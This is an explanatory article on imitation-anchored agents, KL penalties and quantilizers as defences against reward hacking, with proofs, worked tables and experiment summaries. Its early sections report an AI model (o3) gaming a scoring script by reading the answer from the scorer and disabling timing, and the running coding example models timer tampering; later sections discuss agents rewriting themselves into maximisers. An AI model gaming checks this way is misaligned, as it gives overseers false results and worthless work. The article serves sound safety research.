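# Imitation-anchored agents as a defence against runaway optimisation

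## What an imitation-anchored agent is

An imitation-anchored agent is an AI system that pursues a goal but may depart only a limited distance from how humans, or a model of humans, would act. The design is a proposed defence against runaway optimisation. Nobody can write down everything they want from a capable system, and a system that pursues an incomplete description of a goal hard enough may achieve it by disastrous means. People have faults, but they very rarely do such extreme things, so an agent that stays close to human behaviour should rarely do them either.

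The vocabulary comes from decision theory and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards. A policy describes an agent's behaviour by giving the probability of each action in each situation. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The standard idealised agent, a maximiser, takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Reinforcement learning researchers mostly talk of rewards, which arrive step by step and add up to a utility.

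### Proxy utility and true utility

The true utility is what the designers actually want. Since they cannot fully write it down, they give the agent a proxy utility, which only partly matches the true one. *New paper*, a 2015 announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) of work by its researcher Jessica Taylor, gives the example of an agent tasked with winning money on the stock market, whose utility function counts the money but ignores whether the trades cause a crash. Learning the utility function from people does not remove the mismatch. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) treats a reward function fitted to human choices between pairs of outcomes as another proxy, because a set of choices carries limited information about what people want.

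Reward hacking means scoring well on the proxy in a way that does badly on the true utility. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) documents a clear example. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast version of a small numerical program. A scoring script compared the output with a known correct answer and timed the run. o3's code searched the running scorer for the answer it had already computed, returned that answer, and disabled the synchronisation step that the timing relied on. The script scored the program as correct and almost infinitely fast, although it was worthless as a program. The model was not confused about the task, since it answered "no" all ten times METR asked whether such a plan fitted the user's intention.

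The resulting gap can be very wide. METR (2026) later estimated the length of the software tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR trusts neither figure as a measure of the model's ability, but the difference shows how much of a high score can come from hacking.

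Optimising a proxy harder tends to make this worse, partly because of selection. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act in, gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. Height correlates with ability, but anyone who picks the tallest people available and expects the correlation to hold as strongly among them will be disappointed. A more severe effect occurs when optimisation takes the agent outside the range where the proxy and the goal agree. Weak optimisation may give no warning of this. Among honest attempts at a fast program, a shorter measured time does mean a better program, so the scoring script looks fine. That relationship fails when a program reads the answer out of the scorer.

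Optimising a flawed proxy harder does damage when the proxy's errors are large in the places the optimiser searches. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that is wrong by the same constant everywhere still ranks every option correctly, so harder optimisation does no damage.

Marklund and colleagues take the argument furthest, proving that, under stated conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with virtually any fixed goal about outcomes tends to bring about catastrophe, while random or simple behaviour is safe. In their example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network falls over and lies there, but a superintelligent robot maximising some arbitrary function of its camera images would rearrange the world to increase that function's value. The danger comes from competence, and in their model limiting capability by the right amount avoids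 catastrophe and still yields something valuable. An anchor aims for a similar result by limiting how far the agent's behaviour may move from the anchor, without reducing its capability.

### The base policy

The base policy is the pattern of behaviour the agent must stay close to. Designers can build one by recording what many people did when faced with the task. An action that one person in a hundred took gets a probability of 1%. Taylor's quantilizers, which pick at random from the top-ranked fraction of a base policy's actions, can use such a distribution.

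However, an agent that holds a long conversation or manages a project soon meets situations that nobody in the record faced, and the record gives no probabilities for them. The practical alternative is to train a model to predict what a human would do next and use its predictions as the base policy. A language model trained on human writing is one such predictor. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far.

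This choice matters for much of the later dispute. The trusted policy is the behaviour of the real human demonstrators. "Trusted" is a stronger word than the argument needs, because *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) requires only that the demonstrators avoid the particular bad outcomes at issue, not that they be wise or kind in general. Recorded actions are a direct sample of the trusted policy, whereas a learned model only approximates it and may assign some probability to actions that no demonstrator would ever take.

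### Measuring the distance

A divergence is a number that says how far one probability distribution is from another. The usual choice for anchoring is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(agent ‖ base) = Σ agent(a) × log[ agent(a) / base(a) ]

For each action, the log-ratio is the logarithm of the agent's probability divided by the base policy's probability. The KL divergence is the average of these log-ratios over the actions the agent takes. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise, and it is measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. Cohen and colleagues interpret it in terms of an observer who watches the actions and tries to work out which of the two policies produced them. If the agent produced them, the KL divergence is the average amount of evidence the observer gets that it did.

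The divergence depends heavily on the order of the two policies. Suppose the base policy chooses an action once in 10,000 times, and the agent chooses it half the time but keeps the proportions among the other actions the same. KL(agent ‖ base) is then about 3.9 nats, while KL(base ‖ agent), which averages over what the base policy does, is about 0.7. If the action were a thousand times rarer among humans, the first figure would rise to about 7.4 nats and the second would barely change, because an action that humans almost never take contributes little to an average over human behaviour. An agent anchored by KL(agent ‖ base) therefore incurs a large divergence if it makes a very rare action common. Always taking an action gives a divergence equal to the logarithm of one over its base probability, which is 9.2 nats for an action the base policy chooses once in 10,000 times. If the base policy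 never takes the action, the divergence is infinite for any agent that sometimes does, so an agent with a finite divergence never takes it.

Some other measures lack this property. Total variation distance measures only how much probability has moved, so raising one action from 0.01% to 1% adds about as much to the distance as raising another from 50% to 51%. Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent under a total-variation limit raises the probability only of actions that are optimal under the proxy, even if the base policy copies the trusted policy perfectly. If those actions lead to disaster, the entire permitted shift in probability makes disaster more likely.

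### The best policy under an anchor

An anchor can be a price or a ceiling. With a penalty, the agent maximises

E[U] − β·KL(agent ‖ base)

where E[U] is its expected proxy utility and β is the price of one nat, in units of utility. With a KL budget, the designers instead fix the total divergence the agent may use over an episode or a lifetime, say 10 nats, and the agent maximises E[U] within that limit.

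The penalty version has an exact solution. Multiply each action's base probability by exp(U/β), then divide by the sum of the results, Z, so that the new probabilities add up to one:

agent(a) = base(a) × exp(U(a)/β) / Z

Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a proof that needs almost no machinery. Write *p*\* for the policy in the formula. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives U(a) = β·log[*p*\*(a)/base(a)] + β·log Z. Put that in place of U in the objective, and for any policy *p* whatever the objective becomes

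β·log Z − β·KL(*p* ‖ *p*\*)

The first term does not depend on *p*. The second is never positive and is zero only when *p* equals *p*\*, so *p*\* is the unique optimal policy. Physicists have long known the same expression as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. Control theorists arrived at it in the 2000s, and Dymetman observes that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it on their own.

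As β grows, exp(U/β) approaches one for every action and the agent turns back into the base policy. As β shrinks towards zero, the agent turns into a maximiser among the actions the base policy allows. Adding a constant to every utility changes nothing, since the constant cancels when the probabilities are rescaled. The agent multiplies the base policy's odds between any two actions by exp(d/β), where d is the difference in their utilities. This factor is dangerous because it grows exponentially with d, so it can overcome a very small starting probability.

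### A worked example

Suppose a coding agent must speed up a program and has three options. It can tidy the code a little, which has base probability 0.90 and proxy utility 1. It can find a real speed-up, which has base probability 0.0999 and proxy utility 2. Or it can tamper with the timer, an exploit which has proxy utility 10 but base probability 0.0001, because only one demonstrator in 10,000 would try it.

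At β = 1 the three weights are 0.90 × e¹ = 2.446, 0.0999 × e² = 0.738 and 0.0001 × e¹⁰ = 2.203. Dividing each weight by their sum, 5.387, gives the agent's probabilities. At β = 2 the exponents halve, and the weights are 1.484, 0.272 and 0.015.

| Action | Base probability | Proxy utility | Agent at β = 2 | Agent at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy the code | 90% | 1 | 83.8% | 45.4% |
| Genuine speed-up | 9.99% | 2 | 15.3% | 13.7% |
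| Tamper with the timer | 0.01% | 10 | 0.8% | 40.9% |

Halving the penalty on divergence, from β = 2 to β = 1, makes the exploit about 49 times as common, from under one choice in a hundred to two in five. The agent also chooses the genuine speed-up less often. Suppose the proxy values the two honest actions correctly and tampering has no true value. Expected true utility is then 1.10 for the base policy, 1.15 for the agent at β = 2 and 0.73 for the agent at β = 1. Expected proxy utility rises across the same three policies, from 1.10 to 1.23 to 4.82. A little optimisation therefore helps slightly, but more of it leaves the designers worse off than if they had copied the humans, even though the score they can see keeps improving.

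The example also shows how a penalty differs from a budget. The agent at β = 2 uses about 0.043 nats. If the exploit's proxy utility rises from 10 to 20 and β stays the same, the agent tampers 56% of the time, because the gain from tampering has grown while the penalty per nat has not. A hard budget of 0.043 nats would keep tampering below 1.2% however high the exploit's proxy utility. (When a budget binds, the best policy has the same exponential form, with β set so that the agent uses the whole budget.) Designers who use a penalty must therefore have some idea in advance of how large the proxy's errors can get.

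Cohen and colleagues had this problem when they trained a language model with a constant penalty on each token. Once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, it ignored the penalty. When they raised the penalty far enough to prevent that, the agent never learned anything useful. They switched to a fixed KL budget for the whole episode, but the agent may use up a budget all at once. With ten nats, it can take with certainty an action that the base policy would take about once in 22,000 times.

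### Use in language models

Training from human feedback brought the design into wide use. Developers first train a reward model to predict which of two texts a person will prefer. They then fine-tune a language model to produce texts that score well, with a penalty for KL divergence from the model they started with. The reward model is the proxy utility, and the original language model, a predictor of human writing, is the base policy. Cohen and colleagues name ChatGPT as the most prominent case. Safety in the sense of this debate was only part of the motive for the penalty, which also keeps the output fluent and varied. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that a language model trained on reward alone would maximise it by putting all its probability on the single highest-scoring text, which would be a poor result even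 if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Some developers now weaken the anchor or leave it out.

Researchers disagree about how much protection the anchor gives. Taylor's work on quantilizers supports the view that staying close to human behaviour firmly limits expected harm. A more hopeful claim is that an anchored agent can also outperform the people it imitates. Cohen and colleagues dispute both claims. They argue that the protection fails once a learned model replaces the human, because the model cannot rule out behaviour that no human would show. They propose anchoring the agent to a more cautious imitator that asks for help when it is unsure. Another objection is that the anchor is too restrictive, since an agent that must resemble humans may never do the things people wanted a superhuman system to do.

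## Quantilizers and the limit they put on harm

The clearest argument that an anchor limits harm comes from Taylor's 2015 and 2016 work on quantilizers. A quantilizer has one setting, a fraction q between 0 and 1. It ranks the base policy's actions by expected proxy utility, keeps the highest-scoring actions that together make up a fraction q of the base policy's probability, and picks one at random in proportion to their base probabilities. With q = 0.01, it samples from the 1% of the demonstrators' behaviour that scores highest on the proxy. With q = 1, it copies the base policy, and as q approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser over the actions the base policy could take.

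In symbols, for every action ranked above the cut-off,

quantilizer(a) = base(a) / q

and for every action below the cut-off the probability is zero. The action at the cut-off gets whatever probability is left over. An "action" here may be a single choice or a complete plan. The results below concern one draw, and they weaken if an agent quantilizes separately at each step of a long task.

In the coding agent example, the two higher-scoring options, the genuine speed-up (9.99%) and tampering with the timer (0.01%), together hold exactly 10% of the base probability. A 0.1-quantilizer therefore drops the third option, tidying the code, and multiplies the probabilities of the other two by ten. It finds a genuine speed-up 99.9% of the time and tampers 0.1% of the time. Its expected true utility is just under 2.00, compared with 1.10 for the base policy and 1.15 for the agent with a KL penalty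 at β = 2.

A quantilizer uses only the ranking of the actions. If the proxy utility of tampering rose from 10 to 20, or to a million, the 0.1-quantilizer would still tamper once in a thousand times, whereas the rise to 20 took the penalised agent at β = 2 from tampering under 1% of the time to 56%. A KL budget caps the average log-ratio between the agent's probabilities and the base policy's, not the ratio for each action. This quantilizer's KL divergence from the base policy is log 10, or about 2.3 nats, because it multiplies the probability of every action it keeps by ten. An agent limited only by a KL budget of 2.3 nats could tamper about 32% of the time.

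### The guarantee and its proof

Let c(a) be the cost of action a, meaning any harm the proxy utility leaves out. The only requirement is that c(a) is never negative. Taylor's guarantee is that, for every such cost function,

E[c] under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × E[c] under the base policy

The expected harm from a 0.1-quantilizer is at most ten times that from the base policy. For a 0.01-quantilizer, the limit is a hundred times, as MIRI notes in its summary of Taylor's paper.

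The proof starts from the fact that the quantilizer gives no action a probability above base(a)/q. Actions above the cut-off get exactly that, the action at the cut-off gets that or less, and the rest get zero. Multiplying both sides by c(a) preserves the inequality because c(a) is not negative. Summing over all actions then shows that the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the base policy's.

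The cost c(a) can also be the probability that an action causes a particular disaster, in which case the guarantee limits how likely that disaster is. If the base policy causes it once in ten million draws, a 0.01-quantilizer causes it at most once in 100,000. MIRI gives the example of a system told to cure cancer, which might lower cancer rates by increasing some other fatal disease, so that fewer people live long enough to get cancer. This plan could score very well on a badly specified utility function, but the quantilizer would almost never choose it because people trying to cure cancer almost never do.

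The cap on each action's probability is also necessary for any agent that offers the same guarantee for every possible cost function. If a policy gave one action more than 1/q times its base probability, and only that action had a cost, the policy's expected cost would exceed 1/q times the base policy's.

Among all the policies that obey it, none gets more proxy utility than the quantilizer. Let *p* be any other such policy and let t be the proxy utility of the action at the cut-off. Since the probabilities of each policy add up to one, subtracting t from every utility does not change the difference between them:

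E[U] under the quantilizer − E[U] under *p* = Σ (quantilizer(a) − *p*(a)) × (U(a) − t)

If an action scores above t, the quantilizer gives it the highest probability the cap allows, so both brackets are zero or positive. If an action scores below t, the quantilizer gives it zero probability, so both brackets are zero or negative. In either case, their product is at least zero. Actions that score exactly t contribute zero, so the sum is at least zero.

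### Costs the designer cannot list

The proof does not depend on what the cost function c measures, so it holds at once for a market crash, a corrupted database and harms nobody has thought of. But the designers need to believe that the base policy's expected cost is small.

One way to see why the design has this shape is to imagine an adversary who sees the agent's policy and then decides where the hidden costs lie, limited only by a total: the base policy's expected cost may not exceed some number k. The adversary's best move is to load everything onto the action whose probability the agent has raised by the largest factor. Against a maximiser that always takes an action with a base probability of one in a million, this yields an expected cost of a million times k. Against a quantilizer it yields at most k/q. If the proxy never undervalues an action, the quantilizer's true utility is therefore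 at least

E[U] − k/q

Randomness matters a good deal for limiting harm. Ryan Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that many methods combine imitation and optimisation by scoring each action on both and taking the best one. When there are so many possible actions that each has a negligible base probability, always taking one of them multiplies its probability by an enormous factor, and the possible loss has no limit. The KL-penalised agent randomises over actions, but the factor by which it multiplies an action's probability depends on the proxy's values. At β = 1, it made tampering about 4,090 times as likely as it was among the demonstrators.

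### Setting q

The coding example shows how much the results depend on q. The last column covers the case where tampering does serious damage, with a true utility of −100.

| q | Tidy the code | Genuine speed-up | Tamper | Expected proxy utility | Expected true utility, tampering worth 0 | Expected true utility, tampering worth −100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9.99% | 0.01% | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.09 |
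| 0.5 | 80% | 19.98% | 0.02% | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.18 |
| 0.1 | 0% | 99.9% | 0.1% | 2.01 | 2.00 | 1.90 |
| 0.01 | 0% | 99% | 1% | 2.08 | 1.98 | 0.98 |
| 0.001 | 0% | 90% | 10% | 2.80 | 1.80 | −8.20 |
| 0.0001 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 10.00 | 0.00 | −100.00 |

At q = 0.5 the agent is safe but nearly useless, because too much of the work it samples from is mediocre. At q = 0.0001 the kept slice contains only the exploit, so the agent is a maximiser. Some tasks have no good value of q between these. If none of the demonstrators had found a genuine speed-up, every value of q small enough to raise the score noticeably would raise it by tampering. In that case the problem is the proxy, and quantilizing cannot fix it.

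Designers can choose q without knowing where the harm lies. Suppose they know only that the base policy's expected cost is at most k = 0.011. This is the cost that tampering contributes in the last column (a gap of 110 between proxy and true utility, once in 10,000 draws). For each row, E[U] − k/q then exactly equals the figure in that column, and they would pick q = 0.1. The worst case matches the actual case because all the hidden cost is on an action that the quantilizer always keeps.

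Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019), a less technical account for the online forum LessWrong, uses this formula to compare quantilizing with copying the humans. Copying is better if the proxy scores all actions about equally, because departing from the humans then adds risk without any gain. Quantilizing is better when some fairly common actions score well above the average. If the base policy spreads its probability over very many actions, lowering q towards zero eventually makes quantilizing worse than copying, however small k is. This is because the top slice's contribution to the base policy's average utility, q × E[U], shrinks to zero with q, while the corresponding loss, q × k/q, stays at k.

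The practical difficulty is finding k. *MONA* (2025), a paper on a different defence against reward hacking, lists quantilization among the existing options and notes that the right strength for such restraints in general is hard to judge, especially when the overseer cannot detect the hacking as it happens. Records of human behaviour help only a little. Three thousand demonstrations without a disaster are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a disaster rate of one in a thousand, which a 0.01-quantilizer could raise to one in ten.

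Instead of using a fixed fraction, the agent could choose among all actions that score within, say, 10% of the best one. This avoids mediocre work but fails badly whenever an exploit sets the top score. In the coding example, only tampering scores at least 9, so the agent would tamper every time. Capping the proxy utility at a level that honest work can reach fixes this. With a cap of 2, tampering and the genuine speed-up tie for first place, and an agent that chooses between them in proportion to their base probabilities tampers one time in a thousand. But the designers must then know in advance what honest work can achieve, which is easier for making one paperclip from materials on the bench than for curing a disease.

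### Building one from a predictor

*Quantilizers and Generative Models*, another LessWrong post, discusses how someone could build the agent today. The natural way is to train a language model on human writing, prompt it to describe how a good person would carry out the task, draw many answers and keep a high-scoring one. In the simplest version, the designer draws 1/q answers, or ten when q is 0.1, and takes the best. This obeys Taylor's cap, because the chance that an action appears in ten draws is at most ten times its base probability. But it achieves less than an exact quantilizer for the same risk. In the coding example, the best of ten draws is a tidied program 35% of the time, because ten draws often contain no speed-up. Drawing several thousand answers and picking at random from the top tenth comes much closer to the exact design.

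The post expresses doubt that any of this is worthwhile. Selecting the top thousandth takes about a thousand draws and yields about ten bits of selection, where each bit halves the set of acceptable answers. Using the same computation for a larger model might help more. A commenter suggested training a second model on the selected answers, so that the extra computation would be needed only once.

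Its deeper objection is that a quantilizer can become more powerful only by becoming less safe. If an achievement is very unlikely under the base policy, whether that is solving a hard problem in quantum chemistry or taking over the world, only a very small q makes it likely, and a very small q weakens the guarantee in the same proportion. This is correct for achievements far outside the human range, but too strong as a general claim. In the coding example, lowering q from 1 to 0.1 nearly doubles the true utility and makes a rare event ten times as likely, though still rare. Whether that trade-off is good depends on how bad the rare event is and on whether the better actions are already reasonably common among humans. Another commenter answered that quantilizers should be compared with a maximiser, since they were never meant to be safer than the model they draw from.

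Taylor also proposed a way to loosen the trade-off, which she called targeted impact. As MIRI describes it, the designers would require the quantilizer to have a low impact only within some restricted domain. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* questions whether this differs in practice from ordinary quantilizing, because the resulting procedure looks the same.

### Whether the agent would build a maximiser

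Quantilizing is related to an older idea, satisficing, in which an agent accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a set threshold. Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) gives the standard objection. His example is a satisficer with a target of nine expected paperclips, which can stop once it is 90% sure of having made ten. If the agent can rewrite itself, however, one easy way to reach the target is to become a maximiser, since a maximiser of a utility function will generally get at least as much utility as a satisficer would. The satisficing rule allows this, and it is the simpler plan if rewriting is easy and working out a good strategy is hard.

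Readers objected that an agent already above its threshold has no reason to change anything. A commenter on Armstrong's post then constructed a case where it does. A satisficer with a target of nine paperclips enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If it loses, it gets eight paperclips. If it wins, it can accept nine or decline them and get ten. The satisficer would accept the nine because they meet its target, so its expected winnings before the toss are 8.5. A maximiser would take the ten, for an expectation of 9. So before the toss, the satisficer can meet its target only by becoming a maximiser.

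Such rewriting can be subtle. *Mild optimization*, a LessWrong reference page about agents that do not try too hard, notes that an agent's reasoning has many steps at which taking the top-ranked option is as easy as taking a random good one. The page calls satisficing reflectively consistent, because a satisficer would approve of an agent that also satisfices, but not reflectively stable, because it would approve of a maximiser too.

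According to MIRI's summary, maximising can be a good way to satisfice but need not be a good way to quantilize. Writing and launching a maximiser is an action with its own base probability, so the cap applies to it. If one demonstrator in a billion would respond to the task in that way, a 0.01-quantilizer does so with probability at most one in ten million, even if the maximiser would achieve a huge proxy utility.

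This is a good reply as long as the behaviour is rare among the demonstrators, which depends on who they are and what tools they have. Building a maximiser for the task would presumably rank near the top on the proxy, so the quantilizer would keep that action and multiply its probability by the full 1/q. If one engineer in 200 would hand the job to a powerful optimising system, a 0.01-quantilizer could do so half the time. People delegate difficult work to machines when it saves effort, and *Mild optimization* itself raises the possibility that a sufficiently capable human would get lazy and build an AI to do the job.

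### What the guarantee assumes about the unstated goal

Taylor's cost function is never negative. In other words, the proxy may overrate an action but may never underrate one. Carey, who was then at Oxford University, asked what happens without that condition. He writes the true utility as the proxy utility plus an unstated part,

true(a) = U(a) + I(a)

and calls a set of demonstrations k-adequate if the average of I over the base policy is at least −k. The thought behind the definition is that a teacher may leave something out of the instructions, but then has to show it in the demonstrations. Without some condition of this kind no agent can have a guarantee, since the unstated part could make any action terrible.

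Suppose first that I can be positive but never exceeds some number c. Then c − I(a) is never negative, so it counts as a cost in Taylor's sense, and its average under the base policy is at most c + k. A quantilizer multiplies that average by at most 1/q. Rearranging gives Carey's extended guarantee:

E[true] ≥ E[U] − k/q − c × (1 − q)/q

The last term can be large. With q = 0.1 and k = 0.001, the worst-case loss from the unstated part is 0.01 for a designer who is sure that c = 0, but 9.01 if c = 1. The larger loss occurs in the coding example if tidying has a hidden benefit of 1 (perhaps because it makes later bugs easier to find) and the two faster options each have a hidden harm of 9.01. Because the demonstrators mostly tidy, the benefits and harms almost cancel on average, and the demonstrations look adequate. The quantilizer stops tidying and keeps only the options with the hidden harm.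 Ordinary human actions may have large hidden benefits and harms of this kind, which is one of the limits Taylor acknowledged.

Carey also proves that, when the unstated part is bounded above, no other strategy has a better worst case than a suitably chosen quantilizer. A strategy that gives any probability to an action the demonstrators never take can do arbitrarily badly.

The result changes if the unstated part is bounded only below, so that hidden losses cannot exceed c but hidden benefits are unlimited. A maximiser is then guaranteed at least its best proxy score minus c, and an imitator is guaranteed at least the base policy's average proxy utility minus k. Any other policy amounts to copying the base policy some of the time and doing something else the rest of the time, and its guarantee is no better than an average of these two. The quantilizer can do worse than both. In the coding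 example with c = 5, the maximiser's guarantee is 10 − 5 = 5 and the imitator's is about 1.1, but the 0.1-quantilizer's is 2.0 − 5 = −3, because it loses the imitator's protection without getting the maximiser's score. With c = 20, the maximiser's guarantee falls to −10 and imitation becomes the better choice.

If the unstated part has no bound in either direction, only exact imitation has a guarantee. Any departure from the base policy makes some action more common and another less common. An adversary can attach an enormous harm to the first and an offsetting benefit to the second, which leaves the demonstrators' average unchanged but lowers the agent's by any amount the adversary chooses.

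| Unstated part of the utility | Strategy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed true utility |
|---|---|---|
| Never above c | Quantilizer | E[U] under the quantilizer − k/q − c(1 − q)/q |
| Never below −c, no upper limit | Maximiser or imitator, whichever figure is higher | Highest U − c, or E[U] under the base policy − k |
| No limit either way | Imitator | E[U] under the base policy − k |

In *When to use quantilization*, Carey says that for a fully general, autonomous agent it is realistic to assume no limit on either harm or benefit, because actions can have vast and unpredictable effects, both good and bad. Imitation would then be the only option with a guarantee. He is more hopeful about particular tasks, provided they meet several conditions. Doing somewhat better than a human must be enough for the purpose. The humans must have put everything important into either the utility function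 or the demonstrations, and the agent must not make large unseen benefits rarer. The proxy must also reward some departures from ordinary behaviour strongly enough to justify the added risk. Carey leaves open whether any important task meets all these conditions.

These are worst-case results. In practice, no adversary assigns hidden benefits to tidy code, and a designer who knows something about how the proxy fails may do better than the results suggest. But they do show which assumption Taylor's argument depends on most. Her guarantee is strong for tasks where the main worry is an inflated score, as with a tampered timer, but much weaker where ordinary conduct does a lot of good that nobody has written down.

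### Carey's experiments

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a proxy reward that a learning agent could exploit. For each task, he collected runs played by humans, ranked them by proxy reward, and trained a neural network to imitate the top fraction q. He compared this network with one that imitated all the runs and with a reinforcement learning agent trained on the proxy alone.

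| Task | Human runs | Proxy reward | True reward | What the proxy-trained agent did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is | Reaching the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
| Hopper, a simulated hopping robot | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Staying up and moving forward | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely |

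In all three tasks, the proxy-trained agent reached a high proxy reward but a low true one, and the quantilizers beat it. They did much less well against plain imitation. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than the imitator, but those with larger values of q barely improved on it. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. Carey plots results for q = 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, averaged over five training runs, although his description of the method gives a range of 0.125 to 0.5. His abstract says that quantilization outperforms the baselines, but it outperformed the imitator only in Hopper.

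The pattern of results does not match the theory either. Only Video Pinball had an upper limit on the unstated part of the reward, so the quantilizer had a guarantee only in that task. Carey mentions two sources of error that the theorems leave out: the networks learned from a sample of human play rather than the underlying distribution, and they only approximated the behaviour they were copying. The sample sizes may account for some of the results. The top 1% of runs was 38 runs in Hopper, nine in Mountain Car and about four in Video Pinball, which is very little data for training a network. Hopper's proxy was also helpful, because more forward lean was associated with better performance among the human players.

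These experiments trained small networks on simple games, so they are weak evidence of how a quantilizer built on a modern language model would behave. They support the modest claim that selecting among human attempts exploits a flawed reward less than optimising it freely does. *Quantilization*, a LessWrong reference page last edited in December 2024, still describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

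## The argument that an anchored agent can improve on its base policy

Taylor's guarantee caps the harm a quantilizer can do, but it does not imply that the designers gain anything over copying the humans. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove that if the proxy has a certain statistical relationship to the true utility, an agent that scores well enough on the proxy while staying close enough to the base policy must do better than the base policy in true utility. In a talk about the paper, *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, Laidlaw (2025) said that designers who can optimise the right quantity can provably increase the true reward without having access to it.

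### Proxies that correlate with the true utility

Designers usually pick a proxy because it tracks what they want across the behaviour they have seen or have in mind. The paper's definition makes this precise. A policy's occupancy measure is the share of time it spends in each state taking each action, with later moments counting for less. Pick a moment at random according to the base policy's occupancy measure, and note the proxy utility U and the true utility V of what is happening then. The proxy is r-correlated if the two numbers have a correlation r above zero:

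r = E_base[ (U − mean U)/σ_U × (V − mean V)/σ_V ]

The means and the standard deviations, σ_U and σ_V, are calculated under the base policy. In the paper's traffic simulation, a few automated cars share a road with simulated human drivers. The true utility is short commutes and the proxy is average speed. When everyone drives as people normally do, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes.

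This definition lets the proxy be very wrong wherever the base policy rarely or never goes. Older definitions were stricter. Some assumed that the error never exceeds a fixed constant, and one definition of an "unhackable" proxy turned out to allow only rescaled copies of the true utility.

Laidlaw and colleagues then define reward hacking as optimising a correlated proxy and ending up with less true utility than the base policy. This is narrower than the everyday sense. The 0.1-quantilizer in the coding example occasionally tampers with the timer, but it is not reward hacking by this definition because it still achieves more true utility than the demonstrators.

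### The theorem

The theorem measures distance by the chi-squared divergence, written χ²:

χ²(agent ‖ base) = Σ agent(s,a) × [ agent(s,a)/base(s,a) − 1 ]

Here agent(s,a) and base(s,a) are the shares of time that the two policies spend in state s taking action a. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between them, whereas χ² averages the ratio itself, so it grows much faster when the agent makes something rare common. For any agent that never does what the base policy never does, Theorem 5.1 states that

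(gain in V)/σ_V ≥ (1/r) × [ (gain in U)/σ_U − √((1 − r²) × χ²) ]

where each gain is the agent's average minus the base policy's.

The proof starts by rescaling U and V to have mean zero and standard deviation one under the base policy. The rescaled proxy then equals r times the rescaled true utility plus an error with variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from the base policy to the agent can raise the average error by at most its standard deviation times √χ². So the proxy gain is at most r times the true gain plus √((1 − r²)χ²), and rearranging gives the theorem.

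The last term is therefore the largest part of the proxy gain that could be error. A stronger correlation leaves less error to exploit, which is why it permits a weaker anchor. Removing the constants from the right-hand side gives the quantity an agent should maximise,

E[U] − λ√χ², with λ = σ_U × √(1 − r²)

The weight λ falls slowly as r rises, from 0.87σ_U at r = 0.5 to 0.44σ_U at r = 0.9 and 0.14σ_U at r = 0.99.

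To apply the theorem to the coding example, suppose again that tampering has no true value and the proxy values honest work correctly. Under the base policy, σ_U is 0.313, σ_V is 0.300 and r is 0.948. The 0.1-quantilizer raises the proxy utility from 1.10 to 2.01, a gain of 2.90 standard deviations. It multiplies the probability of everything it keeps by ten, so χ² is 10 − 1 = 9 and its square root is 3. The error term is √(1 − 0.948²) × 3, or 0.96. Subtracting it from 2.90, dividing by r and multiplying by σ_V gives a guaranteed true gain of 0.61, compared with an actual gain of 0.90.

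| Agent | Proxy gain, in standard deviations | √χ² | Largest possible error | Guaranteed gain in true utility | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, β = 2 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 2.90 | 3.00 | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| KL penalty, β = 1 | 11.88 | 40.88 | 13.06 | −0.37 | −0.37 |

The last agent has the largest proxy gain of the three, but its divergence is so large that error could account for all of the gain. The theorem rules out only a loss greater than 0.37.

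Carey showed that only exact imitation has a guarantee when hidden benefits and harms are both unlimited. That result does not apply here, because the theorem assumes a known correlation, r. Enormous hidden values would increase the variance of the error and lower r, even if they cancelled on average.

### When the theorem promises no gain

The theorem guarantees a gain only if the proxy gain, in standard deviations, exceeds √((1 − r²)χ²). This condition always fails if the base policy already maximises the proxy. The theorem does not apply if the only way to improve is to do something the base policy never does.

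Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that the guaranteed gain is at most √χ² × (1 − √(1 − r²))/r standard deviations of true utility. This limit is 0.63 × √χ² at r = 0.9 but only 0.15 × √χ² at r = 0.3. With a poor proxy, even in the best case, an agent must move far from the base policy to get a substantial guaranteed gain.

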